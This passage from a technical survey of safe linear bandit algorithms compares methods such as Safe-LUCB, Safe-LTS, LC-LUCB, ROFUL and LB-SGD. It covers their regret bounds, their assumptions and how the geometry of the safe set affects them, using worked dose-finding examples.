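Without a constraint, the standard method is optimism. The learner estimates θ by least squares and plays the action with the highest upper confidence bound,

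θ̂_t·x + β_t‖x‖_V⁻¹.

When the confidence set contains the true parameter, this bound is at least the true reward at every action, so its maximum is at least the reward of the best action x*. The regret in a round is then at most twice the confidence width at the played action, and these widths sum to about d√T. With an unknown constraint, the learner can maximise the bound only over the pessimistic set. If x* lies outside that set, the maximum may be lower than the reward of x*, and this regret bound no longer follows.

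### Safe-LUCB and the regret of safety

Amani and colleagues dealt with this by exploring first. In their setting the loss is μ·x, the constraint is μ·(Bx) ≤ c with B and c known, and the learner observes only the losses. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases:

1. For T′ rounds, it plays random actions with ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S, which are safe for every μ of length at most S.
2. In each later round, it updates the confidence set for μ and plays the action in the pessimistic set with the lowest optimistic loss.

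Unlike SO-PGD, it keeps updating the pessimistic set in the second phase. Let μ̃ be the parameter in the confidence set that makes the played action look best. The regret in a round splits into two parts:

μ·x_t − μ·x* = (μ − μ̃)·x_t + (μ̃·x_t − μ·x*).

The first part is estimation error, which adds up to order √T as in an ordinary linear bandit. The second part, which Amani and colleagues call the regret of safety, is zero or negative whenever x* is in the pessimistic set.

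When x* is not in the set, some scaled-down action αx* is, with α at least 1/(1 + 2W/c), where W is the safety margin at x*. Losses lie between −1 and 1, so the regret of safety is at most 1 − α, which is at most 2W/c. The learner may never have played x*, so only the exploration phase guarantees that W shrinks. After T′ random actions, W is of order 1/√T′, and the regret has the form T′ + T/√T′ + √T. As with SO-PGD, the best T′ and the resulting regret are both of order T^{2/3}.

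### Slack at the optimum

Amani and colleagues get a better regret rate when the constraint does not bind at the best action. Let Δ = c − μ·(Bx*) be the slack at the optimum. Once 2W ≤ Δ, x* is in the pessimistic set and the regret of safety disappears. This takes on the order of d²/Δ² exploratory rounds, up to logarithmic factors. If the learner knows Δ, or a positive lower bound on it, total regret is of order √T.

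In the small example, suppose the equipment cannot deliver a dose above 0.4. The best dose is then 0.4 and the slack there is 0.1. With readings at 0.25 and a margin of three standard errors, about 23 rounds are enough to certify 0.4 (if the estimate comes out at the true value). The number rises quickly as the slack shrinks:

| Highest available dose | Slack at the optimum | Exploratory rounds needed |
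|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 23 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 3,460 |
| 0.499 | 0.001 | 359,000 |

In the last case, treating the slack as zero and exploring for about 11,300 rounds would lead to less regret over a run of a million rounds.

The √T result applies only when there is positive slack at the optimum. If the action set is convex and the loss is linear, x* would then be the best action even without the constraint, so the unknown limit affects only how the learner reaches x*. When the limit changes the final decision, the slack is zero and the T^{2/3} bound applies.

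A designer will rarely know Δ in advance. Amani and colleagues therefore propose a variant, GSLUCB, that computes a lower bound on Δ during exploration and stops exploring once it has explored enough for that bound. In a simulation with finitely many actions, GSLUCB did better than assuming zero slack. They give no separate regret analysis for it, and computing the lower bound can be hard for general action sets.

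### Which feedback allows √T

Amani and colleagues proved no lower bound for the problem and left open whether any algorithm could improve on T^{2/3} when the slack at the optimum is zero.

Later algorithms achieve √T regret with no condition on that slack, but most of them need noisy measurements of both the reward and the constraint value. Moradipari and colleagues note that their proof also covers the original setting when B is the identity matrix. The constraint is then μ·x ≤ c, so each measurement of the loss also measures the constraint value. Pacchiano and colleagues say that their method does not immediately give √T regret for a general B.

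The obstacle is that losses observed at x may carry little information about μ·(Bx), so the learner can play the best action indefinitely without learning how much further it could safely go in that direction. With separate measurements of the constraint, playing an action always reduces the uncertainty about whether that action is safe, and the √T proofs rely on this.

### How optimism gets stuck inside the pessimistic set

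Constraint readings alone are not enough, because the learner may stop playing the actions it needs to learn about. Suppose in each round it gives a dose of either drug A or drug B, with a toxicity limit of 0.5. It knows almost exactly the benefit and toxicity of a unit of A, which are both 1, so the best dose of A is 0.5, with a benefit of 0.5. The true benefit of a unit of B is 1 and its true toxicity is 0.8, so a dose of 0.625 would be safe and give a benefit of 0.625.

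After a few doses of B, the learner estimates its benefit at 0.9 and its toxicity at 1.0 per unit, each with a margin of 0.25. The largest dose it can certify as safe is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and the optimistic benefit of that dose is 0.4 × 1.15 = 0.46. This is less than 0.5, so the learner gives drug A and collects no more data on B.

Waiting doesn't help, because the optimistic benefit of B stays below 0.5 even as the confidence radius slowly grows. For any margin w, that benefit is 0.5 × (0.9 + w)/(1.0 + w). The learner therefore loses 0.125 in every remaining round. Simulations show the same problem. Amani and colleagues found much worse regret when they removed the exploration phase from Safe-LUCB, and Moradipari and colleagues found that plain optimism over the pessimistic set often performed poorly.

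### Mixing safe and exploratory arms

In Khezeli and Bitar's *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, the learner keeps exploring throughout the run, but less and less often. The constraint applies to the reward itself, whose expected value must stay at or above a threshold b. The learner starts with a baseline arm (action) whose expected reward is at least b₀, where b₀ > b. A clinical trial, for example, might allow a new mix of treatments to be at most slightly worse than the current best one.

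When their algorithm, SEGE, explores, it plays

(1 − ρ) × (a safe arm) + ρ × (a random arm).

The weight ρ is small enough that mixing in even the worst random arm lowers the reward by at most b₀ − b. The safe arm is the baseline at first, and later the arm with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward, if that bound is at least b₀.

SEGE plays the greedy arm, the best one according to the current estimate of θ, only if the arm's lower confidence bound is at least b and the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix is at least of order √t. SEGE needs only about √T exploratory rounds, and its expected regret is of order √T log T.

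This small amount of exploration is enough because the set of arms is an ellipsoid. If the estimated direction of θ is off by a small angle ε, the greedy arm moves by about ε along the curved boundary. The reward is nearly flat there, so the loss is of order ε². With an information level of √t, ε² is about 1/√t, and the losses over T rounds sum to about √T. The greedy arm can lose much more on a set with corners, where a small error may move it from one corner to another.

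The constraint is also easier than an upper limit on toxicity. The best arm earns at least as much as the baseline, so it always satisfies the constraint with slack of at least b₀ − b, and the constraint never binds at the optimum.

SEGE's basic guarantee allows a failure probability δ_t in each round separately. Choosing values that sum to at most δ makes it a joint guarantee over all rounds. Khezeli and Bitar's simulation uses δ_t proportional to 1/t², with a total of 0.1. The arms form a disc, and the reward is 2.24 for the baseline and 2.4 for the best arm. The threshold is about 1.79, and every exploratory mixture with the baseline stays above it, with a reward of at least about 1.83. SEGE stayed above the threshold in all 250 runs, while CLUCB, which protects only the cumulative reward, fell below it early in learning. SEGE's regret grew faster at first, then slowed as the algorithm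 explored less.

### Enlarging the confidence set for the reward

Another solution makes the learner more optimistic about rewards than the data require. Pacchiano and colleagues introduced this in 2020 with the algorithm OPLB, for constraints that must hold on average over a random choice of action. Their 2024 version, LC-LUCB, applies the same idea to constraints that every action must satisfy.

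LC-LUCB leaves the confidence set for the constraint alone, so the safety argument does not change. It multiplies the radius of the reward's confidence set by

1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s,

which is also the factor on d√T in its regret bound. (Here r₀ is the reward of the safe starting action and s is its slack.) The furthest safe mixture of the starting action and x* earns less than x* by an amount proportional to the uncertainty about the constraint. The larger radius adds a bonus that is also proportional to the uncertainty, and the factor makes this bonus big enough to cover the shortfall. The learner's best optimistic value is therefore again at least the reward of x*.

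In the two-drug example, a zero dose is safe, with r₀ = 0 and s = 0.5, so the factor is 5. The optimistic benefit of B per unit rises to 0.9 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.15, so a dose of 0.4 now appears to be worth 0.86. The learner gives drug B, and each reading reduces its uncertainty about both benefit and toxicity.

Maximising an upper confidence bound is computationally hard in general, even over a convex set. Pacchiano and colleagues show that it is easy when the action set consists of finitely many line segments that start at the safe action. The learner uses a line search to find the furthest certified point on each segment. The upper confidence bound is convex, so its maximum over the certified part of each segment is at one of the two ends, and the learner only has to compare these endpoints.

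### Random optimism

Safe-LTS, by Moradipari and colleagues, is a version of Thompson sampling, in which the learner adds random noise to its estimate of θ and plays the best action for the perturbed estimate. Safe-LTS restricts this choice to the pessimistic set and gets its extra optimism from the noise.

The learner does not have to be optimistic in every round. It is enough that, in each round, it has at least some fixed probability of overestimating the reward by as much as it needs to. Moradipari and colleagues show that the noise, measured in confidence widths, must exceed

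1 + 2LS/C

with that probability in every direction, where C is the constraint limit. The 1 covers the error in the estimate, and the rest compensates for having to shorten x* to make it safe. Both effects are proportional to the width at x*, so the width cancels. The learner therefore doesn't need a separate phase to make that width small, as it does in Safe-LUCB.

With L = 1, S = 2 and C = 0.5, the required value is 9. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 9 widths exceeds this value in about 16% of rounds. For drug B, that noise has a standard deviation of 2.25 per unit of dose, and the certified dose of 0.4 looks better than drug A about 44% of the time.

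Each round requires solving one convex optimisation problem with a linear objective, which is much easier than maximising an upper confidence bound. The regret bound is of order d^{3/2}√T. The additional factor of √d arises because noise that is large enough in any single direction is about √d times as long overall.

### Choosing a direction, then scaling

The enlarged confidence set and Safe-LTS both use worst-case bounds to fix the amount of extra optimism in advance. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) introduced ROFUL, which avoids this by being optimistic about the constraint as well. The learner chooses the action z with the highest upper confidence bound in the optimistic set, then shortens it to x = γz so that it is certainly safe. For drug B, the largest dose that might be safe is 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67, with an optimistic benefit of 0.77.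 The learner therefore chooses B and gives a dose of 0.4.

The optimistic set contains x*, so the usual argument for optimism works again. It gives

θ·x* ≤ θ·z + 2β‖z‖_V⁻¹.

Multiplying by γ turns z into the played action x, with confidence width w = β‖x‖_V⁻¹. The scaling argument for OSOCO gives 1 − γ ≤ 2w/b. Together, these inequalities bound the regret in a round:

θ·x* − θ·x ≤ 2w(1 + θ·x*/b).

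The safe starting action is the origin, so its reward gap g is θ·x* and its slack s is b. The bound contains only the widths at the actions the learner played, not the slack at the optimum. These widths sum to about d√T.

Hutchinson and colleagues compare ROFUL with the enlarged-set method adapted to the same setting. That method multiplies the reward's radius by 1 + 2S/b, where S is an assumed bound on the length of θ. If the designer sets S much too high, the learner explores more than necessary throughout the run. ROFUL still uses S in its confidence radius, but it has no separate multiplier for the designer to set. ROFUL is no easier to compute in general, since it maximises an upper confidence bound over a set that may not be convex.

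### Perturbing both estimates

S-COLTS (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) combines random optimism with scaling. The learner perturbs its estimates of the reward and the constraints and solves the resulting linear program. It then moves the solution towards the safe starting action until it lies in the pessimistic set.

The same random vector perturbs all the estimates, with opposite signs for reward and constraints, so a draw that raises an action's apparent reward also makes it look safer. In the two-drug example, a draw of z gives B an apparent benefit of 0.9 + 0.25z and an apparent toxicity of 1.0 − 0.25z. B looks better than A when z is above 0.2, which happens about 42% of the time if z is standard normal. If each of many constraints had independent noise, the learner would rarely draw favourable values for all of them.

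Its regret is of order d^{3/2}√T, as for Safe-LTS, but the learner never has to optimise over an ellipsoid and uses the confidence ellipsoids only to calculate how far to scale back. If linear inequalities describe the action set, the learner needs to solve only one linear program per round.

### Constraints met on average, and finitely many arms

OPLB's guarantee is weaker than that of the other algorithms. In each round the learner chooses a policy (a probability distribution over actions) and draws an action from it. With high probability, the average constraint value under every policy it chooses is within the limit, but an individual action may exceed it.

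This relaxation matters most when the actions are separate arms with unrelated costs. A learner that must keep every action safe can only play the safe arm, but one that only has to keep the average cost within the limit can occasionally try an unknown arm. For example, if costs lie between 0 and 1, the safe arm has cost 0 and the limit is 0.1, the second learner can choose an untried arm with probability 10% from the start.

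Pacchiano and colleagues simulated four arms with mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. When average cost is limited to 0.1, the best policy plays the last arm half the time and the safe first arm otherwise, for an average reward of 0.4. The last arm's mean cost is twice the limit, so this policy would break a per-action constraint in about half the rounds. Only the first arm satisfies a per-action constraint, and its mean reward is 0.1.

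The algorithm for this case, OPB, solves a linear program with optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs. With m constraints, some optimal policy uses at most m + 1 arms. For K arms, the regret is of order √(KT), multiplied by a factor that grows as 1/s. Constraining only the average cost may be acceptable for app notifications, where the concern is the overall share of users who opt out, but not for a dose that could seriously harm one patient.

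Per-action safety is possible for a finite list of arms if they share an unknown parameter. Amani and colleagues extend Safe-LUCB to this case, assuming that at least one arm is certainly safe in every exploratory round and that the best arm always has positive slack.

| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Regret, up to logarithms | What stays within the limit | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
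| Safe-LUCB | Loss and constraint share μ; B known; convex action set | d√T if slack at the optimum is positive and known, otherwise d·T^{2/3} | Every action | Hard in general; 2d convex programs with a larger confidence set |
| SEGE | Constraint is a minimum reward; ellipsoidal action set; baseline above the threshold | √T, in expectation | Every action, with a separate δ_t per round | One convex program and a formula for the greedy arm |
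| Safe-LTS | Constraint readings; convex action set; known safe ball | d^{3/2}√T | Every action | One convex program |
| OPLB | Constraint readings; safe action with slack; any action set | d√T | Average over the policy | Hard in general |
| OPB | Cost readings; K separate arms; safe arm with slack | √(KT) | Average over the policy | One linear program |
| LC-LUCB | Constraint readings; safe action with slack; all segments from it available | d√T | Every action | Easy for finitely many segments, hard in general |
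| ROFUL | As LC-LUCB, with the origin as the safe action | d√T | Every action | Easy for finitely many segments, hard in general |
| S-COLTS | Constraint readings; convex action set; safe action with slack | d^{3/2}√T | Every action | One linear program if linear inequalities describe the action set |

### What the simulations add

The regret bounds hide large constants, so simulations are the better guide to choosing among the √T algorithms. Moradipari and colleagues found that, over 10,000 rounds and 20 random four-dimensional problems, Safe-LTS had regret of a similar order to ordinary Thompson sampling given the true safe set. Steadily reducing the noise during the run lowered Safe-LTS's regret further, but they have no proof for that version. Safe-LTS also had lower regret than Safe-LUCB in a two-dimensional problem where the constraint binds at the optimum.

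Moradipari and colleagues compared Safe-LTS with enlarging the confidence set by a factor of 1 + 2LS/C. Enlarging the set did better in many problems but much worse in one, and they concluded that it does not achieve √T regret in general. However, Hutchinson and colleagues later proved a d√T regret bound for the same factor (with L = 1), so the poor result probably reflects a large constant or the simulation's simplified confidence set rather than a slower rate.

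Pacchiano and colleagues found lower regret for LC-LUCB than for Safe-LTS in every setting they report, including ten fixed directions in ten dimensions and random problems on the unit ball in five and ten dimensions. For the ball, they replaced the action set with a finite collection of random segments because LC-LUCB is hard to compute on the full set. Safe-LTS does not need finitely many segments, which may matter more than its higher regret when the action set is large.

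Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with the enlarged-set method on random problems with ten directions, running 30 trials for each range of the limit b. When b was between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower regret on average. When b was between 0.05 and 0.25, average regret was similar, but ROFUL's varied more from trial to trial. On these results, a designer can expect ROFUL to learn faster when the limit is looser, but has little reason to prefer it when the limit is tight.

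## How the shape of the safe set affects regret

The regret bounds for SO-PGD and Safe-LUCB contain constants that depend on the shape of the safe set. These constants can be large because a safety margin removes much more from a narrow corner than from a flat side.

### What a margin removes from a corner

Suppose the safe set is a wedge with half-angle φ, the optimum is at its tip, and the learner has to keep a distance Δ from both sides. A point on the centre line at distance r from the tip is r·sin φ from each side, so the closest point the learner can play is Δ/sin φ from the tip. This formula gives the 1.4 and 11.5 quoted earlier for the corners in SO-PGD's analysis.

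If the designer knows one of the two sides exactly, only the other side needs a margin. The tip then moves along the known side by Δ/sin 2φ, which for a narrow wedge is about half as far as when both sides need a margin.

| Half-angle φ | Distance lost, both sides uncertain | Distance lost, one side known |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.4Δ | 1.0Δ |
| 15° | 3.9Δ | 2.0Δ |
| 5° | 11.5Δ | 5.8Δ |
| 1° | 57Δ | 29Δ |

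The learner needs a margin 8.1 times smaller to lose as little at a 5° corner as at a 45° corner, and this takes about 66 times as many readings. The extra readings matter only if the optimum is in the narrow corner. If the optimum is in the middle of a flat side, the learner loses Δ, however narrow the corners are.

### Shrunk sets and sharpness

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, turn this into a general measure. For a compact set D, meaning one that is closed and bounded, they define three quantities:

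- The **shrunk set** D_Δ contains the points of D that have a whole ball of radius Δ around them inside D.
- The **maximum shrinkage** H is the largest Δ for which D_Δ is not empty. It is the radius of the largest ball that fits into D.
- The **sharpness** of D is the greatest distance from any point of D to the nearest point of D_Δ:

Sharp(Δ) = max_{x in D} min_{y in D_Δ} ‖x − y‖

The "ball" can belong to any norm. When each coordinate has its own confidence interval, for example, it is a cube.

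A round ball has sharpness Δ, the smallest possible value. For a polytope in m dimensions with ordinary round margins, the paper proves

Sharp(Δ) ≤ √m · K · Δ.

K is the largest condition number among all sets of m linearly independent rows of the constraint matrix. It is large when some constraints are nearly parallel. It also depends on how the rows are scaled, so it makes sense to scale each row to length 1 first. For the wedge with φ up to 45°, K is cot φ. The bound is exact at 45°, but at 5° it gives 16.2Δ when the true value is 11.5Δ.

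Like ρ in SO-PGD's analysis, K also depends on constraints that do not meet at a corner of the set. For example, if one side of a square is tilted by 1°, every corner is still within a degree of a right angle, but K is about 115 because the tilted side is nearly parallel to the opposite side.

Sharpness is also at most proportional to Δ for every compact convex set with an interior. The paper proves this by placing each point in a polytope inside the set. A shorter proof uses a fact that Hutchinson and colleagues apply in their work on directional optimism. If a convex set contains a ball of radius r and a point x, then moving x a fraction ε of the way to the ball's centre leaves room for a ball of radius εr around it. For a margin of Δ, it is enough to take ε = Δ/r. With the largest ball, this gives

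Sharp(Δ) ≤ (R/H) · Δ,

where R is the distance from the ball's centre to the farthest point of the set. This bound is exact for a triangle. Long, thin sets have a large R/H and are therefore the difficult ones.

The paper extends the linear bound to nonconvex sets in which every point belongs to some polytope that has an interior and lies inside the set. This condition is not quite sufficient, because the polytopes can be arbitrarily small. For example, a set could consist of a large square and a row of separate small squares, with sides 4⁻ᵏ at distances 2⁻ᵏ from the large one. Every point is in a square, so the set meets the condition, but a margin of Δ eliminates the small squares at distances up to about √Δ, so sharpness is not proportional to Δ.

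### The regret theorem

The sharpness paper studies a learner that knows which outcomes are safe but not how its actions produce them. An action x produces a response Θx with n coordinates, where Θ is an unknown matrix. The learner observes the response with noise, and the true response must lie in a known safety set in every round. In electricity pricing, for example, x could be the prices and Θx the resulting demand, which must stay within the grid's limits. The reward is a known function of the response and changes by at most M per unit of distance.

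The algorithm works like Safe-LUCB, with T′ exploratory rounds. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, its regret is at most the sum of three terms:

- 2M√n·LS·T′, for exploration
- M(T − T′)·Sharp(w), for the distance between the optimum and the shrunk set
- M·max(H, 1)·β·√(8nd(T − T′) log(1 + TL²/(dλ))), for errors in estimating the response

The margin is w = 2√2·βL/√(2λ + qT′), where q measures how well the exploratory actions cover the least-explored direction. The learner must explore until w is at most H, since otherwise the shrunk set might be empty. It therefore needs a lower bound on H to choose T′.

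Both H and the sharpness refer to the set of responses that are safe and that the available actions can produce, so a limit on the actions can create a narrow corner that the safety set does not have. The theorem applies a margin to such limits even though the learner knows them. In a narrow two-dimensional corner with one known side, the margin on that side nearly doubles the distance lost.

If sharpness is at most kΔ, the second term is of order kT/√T′. As with SO-PGD, choosing T′ = T^{2/3} then gives regret of order T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors, for every convex set, and the shape affects only the constant. When T′ is chosen to minimize the bound, the bound grows as k^{2/3}, so replacing a 45° corner with a 5° corner roughly quadruples it.

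### Cusps give a slower rate

Some nonconvex sets narrow to a point more sharply than any wedge. One example is the cusp |y| ≤ x² for x between 0 and 1, with the optimum at the tip (0, 0). At a small distance r from the tip, the centre line is only about r² from the boundary, so a margin of Δ moves the learner back by about √Δ. A margin of 0.01 moves it back by about 0.1, and a margin of 0.0001 still moves it back by about 0.01. Halving the resulting loss therefore takes 16 times as many readings, compared with four times for a wedge.

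If sharpness grows as Δ^p, the second term in the theorem's regret bound is of order T/(T′)^{p/2}. It balances the exploration term when T′ is of order T^{2/(2+p)}, and the regret bound is then of the same order. This is T^{2/3} for p = 1 and T^{4/5} for the cusp, where p = 1/2. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 10,000 and about 63,000 for a million rounds. Keeping T′ = T^{2/3} for the cusp would give a bound of T^{5/6}, or 100,000.

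These rates are upper bounds for one explore-first algorithm, not lower bounds for the problem, so a different algorithm may do better when the safe set has a cusp.

In their work on directional optimism, Hutchinson and colleagues extend ROFUL to problems with a linear reward and responses that must lie in a known convex set. If the set contains a ball of radius r around the starting response, ROFUL has to shorten its proposed action by a fraction of at most 2√n/r times the confidence width at the action it plays. Regret is then of order d√T, even if the optimum is in a narrow corner, and depends on the set's shape only through 1/r. The proof uses the same fact about balls in convex sets as the short sharpness bound. It does not cover the cusp, because some straight lines from the tip to points of a ball leave the set.

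### What the simulation shows

The sharpness paper tests its algorithm on three octahedra. Each has two half-axes of length 10 and a third of length 10, 20 or 30. The reward is the coordinate along the third axis, so the optimum is at the tip of that axis. If each coordinate of the response has an uncertainty of Δ, this tip moves inwards by 3Δ, 5Δ or 7Δ, respectively. The paper reports six runs of 1,000 rounds for each set. Each run uses 100 rounds for exploration, and the plots show regret from the other 900.

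Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that sharpness affects regret and that their results give some support to the sublinear bound. But as with SO-PGD's simulations, a single run length cannot establish a rate. The comparison also does not isolate sharpness, because moving the tip further out makes the best reward two or three times as large, and reaching it requires longer actions, which have wider confidence intervals.

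The three sets have the same maximum shrinkage of 10 only in the 1-norm, where distances are sums of absolute coordinate differences, and not in the Euclidean norm, as the paper states. The Euclidean values are 5.8, 6.7 and 6.9, and the values in the norm that the theorem uses are 3.3, 4.0 and 4.3. The more elongated sets therefore have slightly more room inside, which should not by itself make learning harder.

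### Measuring narrow directions more precisely

A designer who cannot change the safe set can sometimes choose where to measure most precisely. In *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits*, Zibaie, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) consider several users whose responses must jointly satisfy a safety constraint. To protect their privacy, each user adds random noise to their response before reporting it. More noise gives more privacy but widens the confidence interval for that user, so the learner has to leave a larger margin.

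To compare users with different amounts of noise, they rescale each coordinate of the safe set by that user's confidence radius and calculate the sharpness of the rescaled set. For a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, their regret bound is of order T^{2/3}(log T)^{1/3}. They also find a way to distribute the noise so that, under a fixed limit on regret, no user can have more privacy unless another has less. When the responses have no noise of their own, each user's added noise is proportional to the width of the simplex in that user's direction. With sensors in place of users, the same calculation would put the most accurate ones where the safe set is narrowest.

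### A finite list of directions

Some action sets consist of k line segments from the origin, which makes LC-LUCB and ROFUL easy to compute. A doctor might choose between k fixed drug mixtures and adjust the dose. For such sets, Hutchinson and colleagues give an algorithm called Safe Phased Elimination (Safe-PE), whose regret is of order √(dT) instead of ROFUL's d√T.

Safe-PE works in phases of 1, 2, 4, … rounds:

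1. In each round, it considers the longest action it has certified as safe in every remaining direction, and plays the one with the greatest uncertainty.
2. At the end of the phase, it discards directions whose estimated reward is too low.
3. It uses the new estimates to certify longer actions in the directions that remain.

The second step needs extra tolerance, because the best direction can look poor while the learner can certify only a short action in it.

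Safe-PE's better rate comes from its smaller confidence radius. ROFUL's ellipsoid has to cover every direction in d dimensions, so its radius grows as √d. Safe-PE needs only one interval for each of the k directions, because the error at any point on a segment is proportional to the distance from the origin. Within a phase, the choice of actions does not depend on that phase's noise, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid if the noise is independent between rounds. The radius then grows as √(log k). With ten dimensions, 20 directions, noise of scale 1, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the noise part of the radius is 4.9 for Safe-PE and 13.8 for ROFUL. If k is as large as 2^d, log k is proportional to d and Safe-PE no longer has a better rate.

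Safe-PE's regret bound depends better on d than ROFUL's, but it has a factor of 1/b² where ROFUL's has 1/b, and its constants are much larger. For the same run length and noise, with b = 0.5 and bounds of 1 on the other lengths, Safe-PE's explicit bound is smaller than ROFUL's only above about 10,000 dimensions. ROFUL also had clearly lower regret in a simulation with ten coordinate directions, so Safe-PE's advantage in d is mainly of theoretical interest at that size.

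### When one direction is clearly best

The learner can also have lower regret if the best action earns at least h more than any safe action in another direction. Choosing a wrong direction then adds at least h to the regret, and ROFUL can choose one only when its confidence width is large. Hutchinson and colleagues show that, because large widths shrink quickly, ROFUL chooses wrong directions in at most about d²/(b²h²) rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

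PD-ROFUL runs ROFUL until it has played one direction more times than this limit allows for a wrong direction, so that direction must be the best one. It then restarts ROFUL on the one-dimensional problem of how far to go in that direction. For fixed b, regret is of order d²/h + √T, so for long runs the dimension d no longer multiplies √T.

The learner has to know h. For most convex action sets, h is zero because neighbouring directions have almost the same reward. The limit is also very conservative. In the earlier two-drug example, h is 0.125. With noise of scale 0.1, S = 1.5, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, PD-ROFUL would have to give one drug about 2.2 million times before restarting, so it would never restart in a run of a million rounds.

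The √T term remains even with a large gap. This differs from the ordinary linear bandit with a known polytope, where an optimistic learner always selects a corner. There are finitely many corners, so if the best one beats the others by a fixed gap, each mistake adds at least that gap to the regret, and the learner soon stops making mistakes. Regret is then of order log²T divided by the gap.

When the constraints are unknown, the learner may identify the optimal corner without knowing exactly where it is. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) illustrates this with a one-dimensional problem. The action x lies between 0 and 1, the reward is x, and the constraint is a·x ≤ 1/4, where a is either (1 + κ)/2 or (1 − κ)/2 for some small κ. The possible corners are 0, 1 and the point where the constraint binds, which is close to 0.5. The learner can easily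 rule out 0, which earns at least 0.4 less than the optimum, and 1, which violates the constraint by at least 1/8.

The two values of a put the best corner in positions about κ apart, and with noise of scale 1 the learner needs on the order of 1/κ² readings to distinguish them. After t rounds, it therefore knows the corner's position only to within about 1/√t. As in the small example, staying that far below the limit costs a safe learner regret of order √T, even if it never considers a wrong corner. (Chen and colleagues prove that regret and total violation cannot both grow more slowly than √T on all such problems.)

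## Barrier methods for nonlinear constraints

With a linear constraint, a reading at one action also gives information about distant ones. If the constraint curves in an unknown way, readings near the current action reveal little about its value far away. Barrier methods therefore take short steps instead of mapping the whole safe set, and the slack at the current action limits the length of each step.

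*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova et al., 2022) uses this idea to minimise a fixed loss f subject to constraints g_i(x) ≤ 0. It assumes the learner knows an upper bound L on the curvature of each constraint and a starting action with positive slack. Neither the loss nor the constraints have to be convex.

### The log barrier

The learner replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one, which is to minimise

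B(x) = f(x) − η Σ log(−g_i(x)).

Here −g_i(x) is the slack of constraint i. As it approaches zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and B goes to plus infinity. The number η > 0 controls how strong this penalty is. The gradient is

∇B(x) = ∇f(x) + η Σ ∇g_i(x) / (−g_i(x)),

so each constraint pushes the learner away with a weight of η divided by its slack. Halving the slack doubles the weight.

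This example uses the curved constraint from the section on feedback, g(x) = x² + 0.5x − 0.5, whose limit is at x = 0.5. The loss is −x, η is 0.1, and the learner knows only that the curvature is at most 4 (it is actually 2).

| Action x | Slack | Slope of B | Longest safe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.90 | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | −0.58 | 0.081 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.042 |
| 0.45 | 0.0725 | +0.93 | 0.022 |
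| 0.49 | 0.0149 | +8.9 | 0.005 |

The learner moves towards the limit where the slope is negative and away from it where the slope is positive, so it would settle at x = 0.407, where the slope is zero. With η = 0.01 it would settle at 0.490. In a convex problem with m constraints, the loss at the minimum of B exceeds that of the best feasible action by at most mη.

### A step that cannot cross the limit

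The last column of the table follows from the curvature bound. Let s_t be the current slack, and let q be the slope of the constraint in the direction of the step. After a step of length r, the constraint value is at most

−s_t + r|q| + Lr²/2.

Usmanova and colleagues require that at least half the slack remains, so r|q| + Lr²/2 must not exceed s_t/2. A step length that always satisfies this is

r = s_t / (2|q| + √(L·s_t)).

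At x = 0 the slack is 0.5 and the slope is 0.5, which gives r = 0.5/(1 + √2) ≈ 0.207. If the curvature is 4, the constraint value at x = 0.207 is at most −0.5 + 0.104 + 0.086 = −0.31. Its true value is −0.35. Either way, more than half the slack is left. The algorithm also limits the step so that the gradient of B does not change too much along it. This limit is stricter here and allows a move of only 0.102.

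This step rule keeps the learner safe whatever direction it moves in, but without the barrier the learner can get stuck. Suppose the limit is x₁ ≤ 0.5, the loss is −x₁ − 0.5x₂, and x₂ can go up to 1. A learner that starts at the origin and descends the gradient of the loss moves half as far in x₂ as in x₁. Each step uses up at most half of the remaining slack, so the steps keep shrinking and the learner approaches (0.5, 0.25) instead of the optimum at (0.5, 1). The barrier cancels the push towards the limit as the slack shrinks, which lets the learner move along the boundary.

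### LB-SGD: the same step with noisy readings

Usmanova and colleagues call their algorithm Log Barriers SGD (LB-SGD), where SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent. In each step, the learner:

1. takes n noisy readings of the values and gradients of the loss and constraints at its current action, and averages them;
2. puts these averages into the formula for ∇B;
3. computes a lower confidence bound on each slack and an upper confidence bound on each slope;
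4. uses these two bounds in place of s_t and |q| to set the step length.

Each new action is feasible if all the bounds hold. To make the whole run safe with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm sets each bound's failure probability to δ/(mT), where m is the number of constraints and T is the number of steps. Strictly, the proof needs δ/(2mT), because each step relies on two bounds per constraint.

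A designer also has to be careful with the noise scale σ, because the standard deviation of normal noise is too small a value for it. Usmanova and colleagues define σ so that a reading's error exceeds σ√(log(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. At δ = 10⁻⁶, a margin computed from the standard deviation would overstate the slack about once in 10,000 times instead of at most once in a million. Using √2 times the standard deviation corrects this.

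If the learner receives only function values, it estimates gradients from nearby points, as in the multi-point method, but picks those points at random. To keep them safe, it sets their distance from the current point with the step-length formula, replacing |q| with the full length of the constraint's gradient. The learner has not measured that gradient yet, so it must use a known upper bound on its length.

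### How many readings LB-SGD needs

The number of readings grows quickly with the required accuracy ε:

| Problem | Steps | Readings with gradients | Readings with values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 1/ε | 1/ε⁵ | d²/ε⁵ |
| Convex | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | d²/ε⁶ |
| Nonconvex | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁷ | d²/ε⁷ |

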